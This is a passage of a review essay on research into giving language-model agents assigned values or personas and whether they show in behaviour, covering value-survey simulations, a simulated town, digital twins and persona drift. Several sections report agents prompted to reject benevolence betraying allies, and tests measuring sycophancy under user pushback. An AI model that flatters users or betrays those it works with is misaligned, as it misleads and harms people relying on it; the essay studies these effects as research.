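- They gave all ten types equal weight.
- They used the human frequencies of the ten dominant values and left everybody else out.
- They kept those frequencies and divided the remaining 53% evenly among the ten types.
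- They let the model without any description stand in for the 53%.
- They gave more weight to the types whose answers best reproduced the human relations between values.

They then checked whether the population reproduced Schwartz's circle. They used the correlations between values to draw a map on which closely related values lie near each other. They then shifted, rotated and rescaled this map to fit the human one, and scored the match out of 100. The average score over the seven models was 79 with equal weights and 83 when the unprompted model represented people with no dominant value. On the behaviour tasks, equal weights did slightly better, at 61 against 60. The weighting seems to matter less than one might expect, given that a real population doesn't consist of ten equal groups, each with a different dominant value.

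The behaviour scores use the similarity measure from the previous section, multiplied by 100. These are the results with the unprompted model in the population:

| Task | What the agent reports | Human data | Average score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity game | Whether it contributes 15 shekels | 46 students | 78 | 59 to 88 |
| Everyday behaviour | How often it did 85 things in the past year | Samples from four countries | 73 | 60 to 79 |
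| Personality | Agreement with 60 self-descriptions | 246 students | 64 | 55 to 71 |
| Donation causes | How likely it is to give to nine kinds of cause | 1,318 donors | 45 | 37 to 50 |
| Prosociality | How often it helps, shares and cares for others | 585 young adults | 39 | −4 to 60 |

A score of 78 means that largely the same values go with contributing among the agents as among the students, not that the agents made the right choice 78% of the time. No agent represents a particular student, and the agents are simpler than the students. There are only ten descriptions, and none combines two values. They therefore don't include the profile in the 10-dollar example, high benevolence with low power, even though that combination was what mattered in Schwartz's experiment.

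Only the charity game involves a decision. The other four tasks are questionnaires, and one of them covers the past year, although the agent has no past year to report. A model that reports having often helped its neighbours is inventing a history to fit its description. Such answers are still informative, because the model has to infer which habits go with which values, and it evidently does so roughly as humans do. But they show that the model knows how people with certain values behave, which it could know without acting on it.

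Some of the scores are also uncertain. The charity game had 46 students, so each human correlation could easily be off by 0.15. The prosociality test gives one score per agent, so its human pattern consists of few correlations. The researchers mark nearly every result as statistically significant, but their test only checks whether the average of 100 resampled scores differs from zero, and almost any score would pass with enough resampling. On donation causes, all seven models scored between 37 and 50, regardless of size or age. This suggests that the comparison itself is limited, because the human data concern people who already give to charity, while the agents rate how likely they would be to give. Replacing the description with a filled-in questionnaire lowered the average score over all tasks.

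Short descriptions appear to reproduce a good part of the human pattern in several models. The only task that involved a decision gave the best result, but it also had the smallest human sample.

### Personas from real respondents

Researchers with survey data can base personas on real people instead of single-minded types. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) built each persona from one respondent's answers to ten items in the World Values Survey. These items place people on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, an alternative to Schwartz's circle. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression. A language model turned each possible answer into a sentence beginning with "You", and each persona consisted of the sentences for one respondent's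 answers.

Twelve models then answered 35 other questions from the survey as these people. For each country, the researchers averaged the answers over its personas and compared the result with the country's real mean. They did the same with prompts that described a typical human, a typical person from the country, or a person's age, education and similar details. Abels and colleagues found these average errors, as a percentage of the answer scale:

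| What the prompt describes | All ten countries | United Kingdom | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical human | 16.4 | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| A typical person from the country | 15.4 | 11.7 | 17.4 |
| Demographic details | 13.8 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| Values | 10.8 | 8.6 | 12.1 |

An error of 10.8% is about one point on a scale from 1 to 10. Describing values in the prompt helped most for countries that the models' default answers fit badly, such as Ghana. Naming the country did not reliably reduce the error, and for Iceland the error rose from 12.5% to 15.7%.

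The comparison gives value personas an advantage, because they contain real answers from the population the model has to predict, while a country's name contains none. Some questions are also close to the personas' content. For example, the cultural map covers attitudes to religion, and one of the 35 questions is how important religion is in the respondent's life. Still, value personas beat country names on most questions, so a few easy ones don't explain the result.

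The sentences also worked better when the researchers had asked for wording that discourages wider conclusions, so that a sentence about opposing homosexuality would not make the persona conservative on every issue. Without this precaution, the models apparently inferred too much from each sentence.

Even the value personas gave answers that varied less than people's. Abels and colleagues corrected this afterwards by adjusting the probability *p* of each answer *r*:

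*new p ∝ p^(1/T) × e^(βr)*

A higher *T* spreads the answers out, and the researchers choose *β* so that the mean doesn't change. They set *T* using human answers to the other questions, so the method needs real data from the same survey. This correction, rather than the prompts, brought the spread much closer to the human one. The researchers don't claim to predict individual respondents, and they tested behaviour only through survey answers about things like boycotts and attending religious services.

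### Sharing and attacking in a simulated town

In these studies, the agent's answers have no consequences. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put agents in a town where their choices affect everybody. The main version has 25 residents, all run by GPT-4o, and three factories that together produce at most 25 units of money a day. Living costs about one unit a day, and residents start with enough savings for roughly a week. A factory with few workers is inefficient, but each additional worker takes a share of its output.

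Each day, residents exchange messages and then either choose a place to work, explore the town, do nothing or pay to add a new resident. They can also give someone money or attack someone. A successful attack removes the victim from the town and gives the attacker the victim's money. Attacks are more likely to succeed when the attacker is richer than the victim.

For each of Schwartz's values, the researchers had GPT-4o write one prompt that embraces the value and one that rejects it. They compared towns that used these prompts with towns that had no value prompts. The paper labels the rejecting prompts "without" the value, which is misleading because they reject the value rather than leave it out. The prompt against benevolence, for example, describes someone who pursues their own advantage and disregards other people's well-being.

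On a six-point values questionnaire, GPT-4o scored 5.5 on benevolence by default, 5.9 with the embracing prompt and 1.2 with the rejecting one. The default was already near the maximum, so most of the difference between the two prompts comes from the rejecting one. For power, the default was 3.2, and the prompts shifted the score substantially in both directions, to 6.0 and 1.1.

Towns whose residents all rejected benevolence or security quickly collapsed, while an emphasis on power or stimulation kept the population low. The researchers also estimated that a thriving town without value prompts could lose 19 residents before its decline became self-reinforcing, compared with about 5 when half the residents rejected benevolence and about 11 when residents rejected power. Judging from the logs, rejecting power may have lowered the number because these residents cared so much about equality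 that they had little interest in expanding.

To count cooperation and betrayal, the researchers had GPT-5 label the logs, and they found no errors in 30 samples that they checked by hand. They report a "social capital" score based on cooperation minus betrayal. Their formula simplifies to

*social capital = cooperation ÷ (cooperation + betrayal)*

The score fell from about 0.9 in the baseline town to 0.7 as more residents received power prompts, which means betrayals rose from about one in ten of these events to three in ten. Across runs, betrayal frequency correlated at 0.87 with prompts for power and at −0.87 with prompts against it. In one log from a town that rejected benevolence, a resident gives money to an ally to strengthen their alliance and later attacks that ally with the message "Sorry, it's just business."

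Other effects were less predictable. Power prompts were also associated with more cooperation (0.67), perhaps because alliances help someone who wants control, and benevolence prompts were associated with more flattery of powerful residents (0.79).

The study has some good controls. The rules of the town were the same in every condition, the embracing and rejecting prompts often had opposite effects, and the population results looked similar with a Mistral model. The benevolence result also held in a town of 100. But three runs per condition are too few to support the paper's more precise claims about tipping points, which it places anywhere from 25% to 75% of residents depending on the value.

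The effects are also hard to attribute to individual values. The researchers checked whether related values moved as Schwartz's theory predicts when they changed the target value, and on average just under half did. That is about the rate a coin toss for each value would give, though they describe it as high consistency. The template for every resident also contains a role, with the value prompt inside it, and the instruction "Stay fully in character", although the researchers say the agents have no explicit role-play. Some of the effect may come from that instruction.

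### What the prompts cause

In the steering experiments, researchers varied the value description and kept the task the same, so the text caused the differences in answers. The effect on questionnaire answers holds for models from several developers. The evidence on choices is much narrower, since it comes from a hypothetical game and a simulated town.

The prompt that changes the decisions may also contain more than a value. Zhang's prompt for power mentions strength and survival, which are close to the subject of a game where strong residents attack weak ones. A fair control would be an equally forceful prompt about something other than values, but the study has none.

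Its conformity prompts come closest to one. The embracing prompt raised GPT-4o's conformity score from 4.8 to 6.0, and the rejecting prompt lowered it to 1.1. Yet towns full of conformists and towns full of rebels had almost the same population over time. Forceful wording and a gap of nearly five points on a six-point questionnaire are therefore not enough to change a town much.

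## Where assigned values fail to reach behaviour

Little can be concluded from the similarity between Zhang's towns of conformists and rebels alone, because people's values affect a town's size only indirectly. A more direct test is to use the same persona for a questionnaire and a task, and compare how much the persona changes the answers to each.

### Agreeable on the questionnaire

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025; not the Han who led the *Value Portrait* study) ran this test with personality traits instead of values. It tested 12 models, from small versions of Llama and Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered with personas such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate" and, for comparison, with generic instructions or none.

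Agreeable people tend to go along with others, so the agreeable persona's task measured sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma with yes or no. It then saw the dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer, and the researchers recorded whether it switched. A second persona was disciplined and goal-oriented. People with strong self-regulation usually take fewer risks, so this persona played a card game to measure risk-taking. The model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earned points, and the first bad card cost points and ended the game.

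The researchers analysed the results in reverse, using a score to predict whether the persona had been in the prompt:

*log odds that the persona was present = constant + β × score in standard deviations*

They also controlled for the model and its settings. A β of zero means the score doesn't help predict whether the persona was present. In their main example, β was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and a statistically insignificant 0.03 for sycophancy. A questionnaire score one standard deviation higher therefore multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03.

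| Persona | Measure | β across three prompt formats |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Disciplined | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Disciplined | Cards turned over | −0.14 to 0.20 |

The effect on sycophancy was statistically significant with some wordings. When an effect is this small, β is close to the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, and a difference of 0.32 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16, slightly below the usual human correlation of 0.20 between a broad trait and a single act. With the best wording, the agreeable persona changed behaviour about as weakly as agreeableness does in people, while its effect on the questionnaire was disproportionately large.

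Self-reports were also poor predictors when the models had no trait persona. Han and colleagues compared six traits with behaviour on five tasks, which were the ones above plus tests of implicit bias and two forms of honesty. About 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and only 52% of those had the direction that psychologists find in people, where chance would give 50%. Self-reported agreeableness went with more sycophancy in the large models and less in the small ones. This is a harsh test, however, because one model's runs differed only in a line of generic instructions, the random seed and the temperature (a setting for how much answers vary), so there was little real variation in personality from which to predict behaviour.

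Agreeableness overlaps with benevolence, but agreeableness is a trait, which describes how someone typically behaves, while benevolence is a value, which describes what they consider important. Han and colleagues name Schwartz's values questionnaire as a next step.

### Recognising a value and holding it

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used Schwartz's ten values in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 write actions expressing each value. Their dataset, ValAct-15k, contains 15,000 questions with four options each. In one, a separated parent is upset that the father of their three-year-old wants to take the boy to his new partner's house, where there will be a bouncy castle. The parent can insist on a say in all such plans, propose a meeting with the father, focus on how much fun the boy will have, or appeal to family traditions.

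Ten models picked the most appropriate action in a set of scenarios and, in separate conversations, filled in a 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Five came from American developers (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick) and five from Chinese ones (Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM 4.5). Fifty-five people recruited in the United States also answered the questionnaire, followed by about 110 of the scenarios, and 47 of them passed the attention checks. The correlation between the ten questionnaire scores and how often the choices favoured each value was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people.

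Huang and colleagues compared ten values with one another, so these figures indicate whether the values that rank high on the questionnaire also rank high in the choices. Schwartz's correlation of 0.38 between benevolence and cooperation measures something else, because it compares many students on one value and one behaviour. Correlations over ten points are also very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around 0.32 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.8, which is too wide to distinguish the models' correlation from the people's, or either from zero.

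To test assigned values, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V3 a target value for each question. The models first had to identify the action that best reflected the value. In a second condition, they had to answer as a person who strongly holds it. Accuracy averaged 88.7% in the first condition and fell in the second. Gemini's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9 percentage points on average and by 6.6 when the assigned value was achievement. The researchers call this "role-play resistance".

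The effect is smaller than its name suggests. No model lost more than 3.9 points on average, so accuracy with a persona was still about 85% or higher, compared with 25% for random choice. Two human experts, who only had to identify the matching action, were right 91% of the time on a sample. The loss rose to as much as 10% when the researchers kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly in the first condition. Some loss is inevitable there, because the score starts at 100% and any inconsistency between the two conditions lowers it. The experiment is better evidence that personas affect choices than that they don't.

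### Profiles that never appear in conversation

The models in ValAct-15k had one value to express and four options to choose from. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) used far more detailed personas. Each of 1,238 agents had the background of a real World Values Survey respondent, including age, religion, job and education, and a randomly assigned conversational style. Each agent also had a high, medium or low position on both axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first.

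The agents then discussed topics related to their occupations, such as the retirement age or limits on water use for farmers. Each agent had about six conversations with different partners and carried a summary of earlier conversations into later ones. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged from the transcripts which values an agent had expressed. Under the strict criterion, an agent counted as faithful to its profile if it leaned towards the assigned side in its first two conversations.

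| Model | Faithful at the start | Faithful at the start, no demographic details | Changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 71% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 68% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32% | 39% | 6.4% |

More than half of the agents failed to express their assigned values at the outset. A more lenient criterion, which also accepted a balanced position, raised the share of faithful agents only to between 37% and 53%. Few agents changed afterwards, so the problem was that they had never adopted the assigned profile.

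Failures were much more common for moderate profiles. With Gemini, the odds of failure were about 29 times as high for an agent in the middle of its axis as for one at the survival end. This is partly because the strict criterion counts a balanced position as a departure. But moderate profiles are common in real populations, and the simulated societies lost many of them. In the survey sample, 20% of people were in the middle on both axes. By the end of the conversations, this share had fallen to 13% for GPT-4o and about 7% for the other two models.

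A persuasive style multiplied the odds of failure by about 5 for GPT-4o and 3 for the others. Atif and colleagues suspect that an agent told to persuade uses whatever argument sounds effective, even if it doesn't fit the agent's profile. Faithfulness rose when the researchers removed demographic details, so these may also interfere with the profile. However, that comparison used only 82 agents, chosen to cover the different combinations of values, so part of the improvement may come from a different mix of profiles. The researchers regard all their percentages as approximate, because judging values from a conversation is subjective.

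Personas can also fade over a long conversation. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stable Personas* by giving seven models personas with strong, moderate or mild symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A neutral partner asked each agent about its workday, and after 6, 12 and 18 turns the agent rated its own symptoms on a 36-point scale. Three of the models, GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, also rated the agents' symptoms from the transcripts without seeing the personas.

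For strong personas, the self-rating barely changed, from 28.2 to 28.4, while the observers' rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The steady self-rating is unsurprising because the agent could still consult its description whenever it filled in the questionnaire. The fall in the observers' rating is harder to interpret. The conversation may have moved to subjects where symptoms don't come up, or the observers may have judged longer transcripts differently, as Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge.

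They also found that the persona accounted for 89.5% of the variation in observers' ratings of single workday descriptions, so it clearly affected more than the questionnaire. But a workday story is still a kind of self-description. The agent gives up nothing by writing it and doesn't have to make a choice.

### Thinking before answering

Reasoning about values before answering might help a model that recognises a value but doesn't act on it. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested this with a framework called VALDI and 4,941 requests for advice. For each request, a model first stated whether its advice should encourage each of Schwartz's ten values, discourage it or stay neutral. In separate tasks, the model replied to the user either directly or after four written steps of reasoning. GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it then judged which values the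 replies encouraged or discouraged.

The researchers scored agreement by calculating F1 separately for "encourage", "neutral" and "discourage" and averaging the three. Their comparison of four models used about 500 of the requests:

| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
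| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Reasoning reduced agreement in three of the four models and slightly increased it in Gemini 3 Flash. Rakshit and colleagues use the term "pseudo-deliberation" for reasoning that mentions values without making the reply match them. GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice, while security and universalism were more likely to remain.

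The harm from reasoning was small. A second measure adds up the steps between stated and expressed values across all ten, where "encourage" is one step from "neutral" and two from "discourage". On the full dataset, GPT-4o's direct replies averaged about 3.4 steps per request, and its reasoned replies about 3.6.

Some of the remaining gap may be an artefact of the scoring, which treats any value a reply doesn't mention as neutral. A reply meant to encourage six values must therefore include all six to get full marks, though good advice is usually more selective.

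The researchers also tried to repair the mismatch by having other models check GPT-4o's finished reply against its stated values and rewrite it up to twice. Agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while rewriting the reasoning instead raised it by only about 0.01. The final score favours the repair because both used the same judging method, but human raters who didn't know which reply was which also preferred the rewritten replies in about two thirds of the comparisons that were not ties. Checking the reply therefore seems more useful than improving the reasoning. The values in VALDI were the model's own, though, and an agent with an assigned profile might benefit more from stopping to consider what its character would do.

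### Default preferences

A model's default preferences may be too strong for a persona to override. The ValAct-15k results seem to support this, because the value profiles of any two models' choices correlated at 0.99 or higher. Rakshit and colleagues likewise suspect that training for socially acceptable answers removes the values of power and achievement from GPT-4o's advice.

But the average human profile in ValAct-15k also correlated at 0.99 with that of the models. Some options were probably better advice than others, whatever one's values. When Huang and colleagues assigned a value, the models mostly chose the action that matched it. The models were least accurate for achievement and benevolence. If default preferences were the obstacle, benevolence should have been among the easiest values, since it ranks near the top in the models' own questionnaire answers.

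The simulated discussions don't fit this explanation well either. Earlier research generally found that language models lean towards Western, liberal views, which would put them near the secular and self-expression ends of the map. In the simulation by Atif and colleagues, the most common shift was towards survival values, and all three models showed it. The topics may be the reason, since a conversation about farm prices or unemployment benefits is largely about economic security, and even an agent with moderate values will probably talk about it.

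### Tasks that leave no room for the persona

The same topics, such as remote work policy, gave agents few chances to show whether they were traditional or secular, a difference that has much to do with religion, family and authority. Han and colleagues' card game has a similar problem. Its instructions give the numbers of good and bad cards and tell the model to maximise its points, so a disciplined character and a careless one might both work out the best number of cards to turn over.

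Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) measured how much the task determines behaviour in *The Story Shapes the Agent*. They built three detective games in which an agent can read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around. The games had the same structure and differed only in their story, which was about a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a diamond theft. Three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-OSS-120B) played each game with ten personas that described learning styles, such as a preference for careful reading.

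The story explained between 5 and 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Agents talked most in the medical story, read most in the computer story and tested most in the crime story. The personas did matter within a single story, where some always succeeded and others never did. But a classifier trained to recognise the ten personas in one story identified them in another only 10.4% of the time, when guessing would give 10%.

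A persona can therefore have a strong effect in one setting without producing a recognisably similar character in another. A value profile that works in one game may not work in a different simulation. Han and colleagues tested each of their trait personas on only one behavioural task, which is a reason to doubt general conclusions from their results.

### Descriptions too general for the act

The principle of compatibility implies that a description as general as "agreeable" should only weakly predict a single yes-or-no answer in the sycophancy task. Much of the models' apparent failure may therefore reflect an unrealistic expectation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) used more specific questions for this reason in a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, but still found that personas made self-reports more stable without bringing behaviour into line with them.

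Wang, Lester and Srivastava tested the wording of the persona. One persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation", which points directly to the action of talking. They rewrote it in abstract terms such as "dialogic sense-making", keeping roughly the same meaning but not mentioning conversation. They measured consistency by correlating the persona's pattern of behaviour across pairs of stories, after subtracting what was typical of each story. The rewrite lowered consistency from 0.22 to 0.01. For a second persona, instructed to examine every resource once, an abstract version lowered it from 0.86 to 0.37.

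The second result is more convincing. Randomly shuffled personas exceeded 0.33 in 5% of cases, so the initial 0.22 was already a weak signature. The abstract versions also used a lot of jargon, which may have made them harder to follow as well as less specific. Still, this is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers changed the description and kept the games the same.

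Value descriptions, such as "Benevolence is important to you", are usually fairly abstract. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) is more specific and gives each agent an intention about what to do when a choice carries risk, instead of a label such as "risk-averse". An intention is close to an instruction, which is a disadvantage for research on values. If an agent is given the intention to share its money and then shares it, that reveals little about benevolence.

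### Behaviour that is hard to measure

A persona can't predict a behaviour that the test measures inconsistently. Kocielnik and colleagues ran the sycophancy task in two kinds of conversation, and the two sets of scores were on average uncorrelated (−0.02). Random noise explains only part of this, since some models had strongly negative correlations. In one kind of conversation the model had just answered a questionnaire, which probably changed its behaviour. Whatever the cause, a single sycophancy score is a poor guide to how a model will act elsewhere.

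Judging values from text adds more error. The judge in VALDI agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62 out of 1, and the simulated societies also depended on one model's reading of the transcripts. Such errors tend to hide links between values and behaviour, so the true gaps are probably smaller than the published ones. But they can't explain all of the gaps. The observers in the ADHD study agreed closely with five psychologists on a sample of 20 workday stories, and they still rated the strong personas much lower than the agents rated themselves.

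### Why value prompting can still work

The earlier results on value prompting seem to contradict this, since short value descriptions reproduced much of the human pattern in a charity game. Part of the difference comes from how the studies scored personas. Yehudai and colleagues used a similarity score that ignores the size of effects, so a persona that makes agents only slightly more generous can score very well if its influence is humanlike. Han and colleagues tested whether one task revealed the presence of a persona, and a slight effect will rarely reveal one.

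The prompts also differed in context. In the charity game, the model read two sentences about one value and immediately faced a decision to which that value clearly applied. Atif and colleagues' agents had to combine two value positions with a biography, a conversational style and a partner's arguments, often on a subject with little connection to their values. Many of these agents held moderate positions, which give a model less to act on than "greatly values power". Most successful tests of value prompting have used characters with strong, one-sided values.

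Prompts can clearly change behaviour in some settings. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites studies in which personas changed risky choices and safety-relevant behaviour, and others in which self-reports did not match behaviour. An assigned value seems most likely to affect a decision when the description is short and extreme, the choice comes soon after it, and one option plainly expresses the value. Few real decisions meet these conditions, and a simulation of everyday life will include many that don't.

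### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-4o and models of similar age. The newest large models, GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are about a year old and were tested only in the ADHD study, which involved neither values nor choices. The results therefore don't establish how a model from late 2026 would act on an assigned value profile.

More capable models may do better. Of the 12 models Han and colleagues tested, only Qwen3 235B had links between traits and behaviour that matched the human direction more often than chance, at 82%. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, was the least faithful to its profiles in the simulated discussions, and Gemini 3 Flash, the newest model in the VALDI comparison, was the only one that reasoning helped. But in the ADHD study, observers' ratings of strong personas fell over 18 turns by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1, more than the 4.8 points for the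 much older Llama 3.3, although they fell by only 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

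## Where assigned values determine choices too strongly

An agent can also fail because its assigned values determine its choices too strongly. To detect this, a researcher has to know how weakly the same value profile predicts real people's choices.

### A synthetic double for each respondent

Suchecki and Florès made the comparison with 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. For each participant they wrote a persona with 31 details: the country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and the person's answers to the 21 items of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 other survey questions as that person, covering trust, politics, immigration, income differences, authority, climate change, religion and satisfaction with life. Each question had its own conversation, so a model couldn't keep its answers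 consistent by looking back at earlier ones.

The researchers then used the same regression method to predict the people's answers and the models' answers from the 31 details. They tested each prediction on respondents they had left out when fitting it. The prediction for people also serves as the "typical answer" for a profile.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the profile explains (total human variance = 1) | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
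| Variance it leaves unexplained, on the same scale | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Share of the group's own variance explained | 19% | 70% | 73% |
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The profile produced 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. About four fifths of the variation among people comes from things the profile doesn't capture, such as personal history, passing moods and careless answers. The models reproduced less than a third of that part.

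The gap was largest on whether children should learn obedience and respect for authority. Relative to the total variance in people's answers, the profile explained variance of 0.23 among people and 1.22 in each model, so the models' answers varied more between profiles than people's answers varied in total. Interest in politics was the main exception. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 89% of its personas, compared with 33% of people, which left little variation for the profile to explain.

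Measurement error in the survey can't explain why people are less predictable than GPT-5-mini. To do so, it would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer. Asking the model repeatedly doesn't recover the missing variation either. When GPT-5-mini answered three times as each of 1,000 of the personas, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation that the profile leaves unexplained in people.

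The last two rows of the table show that the models followed the typical answer for a profile more closely than real people do, but predicted any particular person's answers poorly. If a model's answers reflect only what is typical, their correlation with an individual's answers should be roughly their correlation with the typical answer multiplied by the correlation between the typical answer and the individual's. This product is 0.26 for Gemini and 0.24 for GPT-5-mini, close to the observed 0.28 and 0.26. Nearly all of the models' success in predicting individuals therefore seems to come from matching the typical answer for a profile.

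The models didn't describe the type especially well either, since the regression predicted individuals at 0.44 from the same details, though it had the advantage of learning from thousands of other respondents' answers. The models' average answers were also off by about half a standard deviation, usually towards more political engagement, more concern about the climate and less respect for authority.

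### Which details drive the answers

The 31 details overlap, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. Suppose that, on their own, caring for nature explains 30% of the variation in worry about climate change and education explains 20%, but the two together explain 40%. If caring for nature enters the calculation first, it gets credit for 30 points and education gets 10. If education enters first, each gets 20. A *Shapley decomposition* averages over the possible orders, which gives caring for nature 25 points and education 15. The credits always add up to the total, which is 40 here. With 31 details there are far too many orders to try, so Suchecki and Florès averaged over a random sample of them.

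| Share of the explained variation | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 32% | 14% | 9% |
| Age, education, income and similar details | 31% | 33% | 21% |
| Personal values | 37% | 53% | 70% |

The profile also explains more in total for the models than for people, so values influence the models' answers between four and five times as much as they influence people's.

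The models gave the most weight to whichever value was closest in meaning to the question. On whether the government should reduce income differences, the item about equal treatment accounted for 67% of the explained variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, 48% in Gemini's and 14% in people's. For people, country accounted for the largest share. Living in Sweden or Bulgaria probably affects opinions about redistribution in many ways that the country's name in a persona doesn't convey.

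The most influential detail received about a third of the credit for the answer in both people and models, so the models did not simply use fewer details. They differed from people in which details affected the answer and how strongly.

Some of this could come from the prompt. The researchers always put the values at the end of the persona, immediately before the question. They also wrote every prompt in English, which may have weakened the influence of the country. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic survey samples, but warning against using them in place of individuals hardly serves the company's interests. The larger limitation is that all 15 outcomes are survey answers, so neither the real nor the simulated participants had to make a decision.

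### Taking the leading details away

A Shapley share shows which details are associated with the answers, but not whether the model would answer differently without them. The researchers therefore edited 1,000 personas to remove the three details with the largest shares for each question, then had GPT-5-mini answer again. For life satisfaction, for example, these were income, health and main activity. In one version they deleted the lines, and in another they kept them but changed the entries to "Not Recorded".

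Deleting the lines reduced the variance explained by the profile from 0.427 to 0.230, and blanking the entries reduced it to 0.219. These similar results suggest that the lost information caused the drop, rather than the shorter prompt. About 53% of answers changed after deletion, compared with 30% between two identical runs.

The model also relied more on the other 28 details when the top three were hidden. Those details explained 0.184 of the human variance with the full persona and 0.230 without the top three, which made up for about a fifth of the loss. Hiding the top three made the answers more uniform on average, although one might expect less information to make them more varied. The most common answer's share rose from 45% to 55%.

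The averages combine very different results for individual questions. On life satisfaction, the profile explained only a tenth as much variation as before. On admitting immigrants from other ethnic groups, it explained a quarter more, and the most important detail was now whether the person liked trying new things.

In an earlier experiment, Suchecki and Florès removed only the leading detail. The second-ranked detail then became the strongest predictor for 13 of the 15 questions, which they describe as the most direct evidence that the model works down an ordered list of cues. But this would happen even if the model kept using every remaining detail exactly as before. The rise from 0.184 to 0.230 is better evidence that the model substitutes one cue for another.

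### Adding more detail

A longer profile might capture more of what makes someone an individual than 31 details do. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", models prompted with one real person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. The researchers then gave the same people and their twins the same tasks in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes.

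| What the prompt contains | Correlation with the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 or so answers | 0.20 | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.15 | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.08 | 0.734 |
| (Random answers) | 0.00 | 0.629 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. Compared with a short demographic sketch, the extra answers made the twins somewhat better at ranking people by their answers, but no more accurate at predicting what each person said. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied less than people's, and they list stereotyping among five systematic distortions. In a separate analysis that Suchecki and Florès cite, Florès found that twins built from the same kind of data were easier to predict from a few details than the people they represented. A longer profile may give the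 model more cues to apply rigidly.

### Choices the profile should leave alone

An over-determined profile can also affect decisions that have nothing to do with it. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed a persona from cautious to risk-seeking and had it choose between two phone cases with the same price, fit and grip, one vivid tangerine and the other muted pewter. They measured the unwanted effect as

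*shift = |P(tangerine if risk-seeking) − P(tangerine if cautious)|*

Some shift in colour choice is defensible when the prompt doesn't mention colour, because people who like risk may also tend to like bright things. Similarly, Hyland's personas changed on values that the prompt hadn't named, and this counted in their favour because the changes followed Schwartz's circle. Ren's team therefore also tested prompts that stated either a clear colour preference or no consistent preference. A person without a preference needn't pick each case half the time, but their choice shouldn't depend on their attitude to risk.

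Across 477 test situations and five open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), the shift exceeded 0.15 in at most 3.6% of situations for any model when the prompt stated a clear preference, but in 38% to 76% when it stated none. The researchers call this difference the *neutrality gap*. It also appeared when the assigned trait was patience and the choice that should have stayed the same was about sound or screen layout.

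A test that only checks whether agents follow stated preferences would miss the problem, and so would asking the agents about those preferences. In 515 of 800 cases across 160 further questions, the models correctly answered that the persona had no preference, but the assigned trait still swayed the choice.

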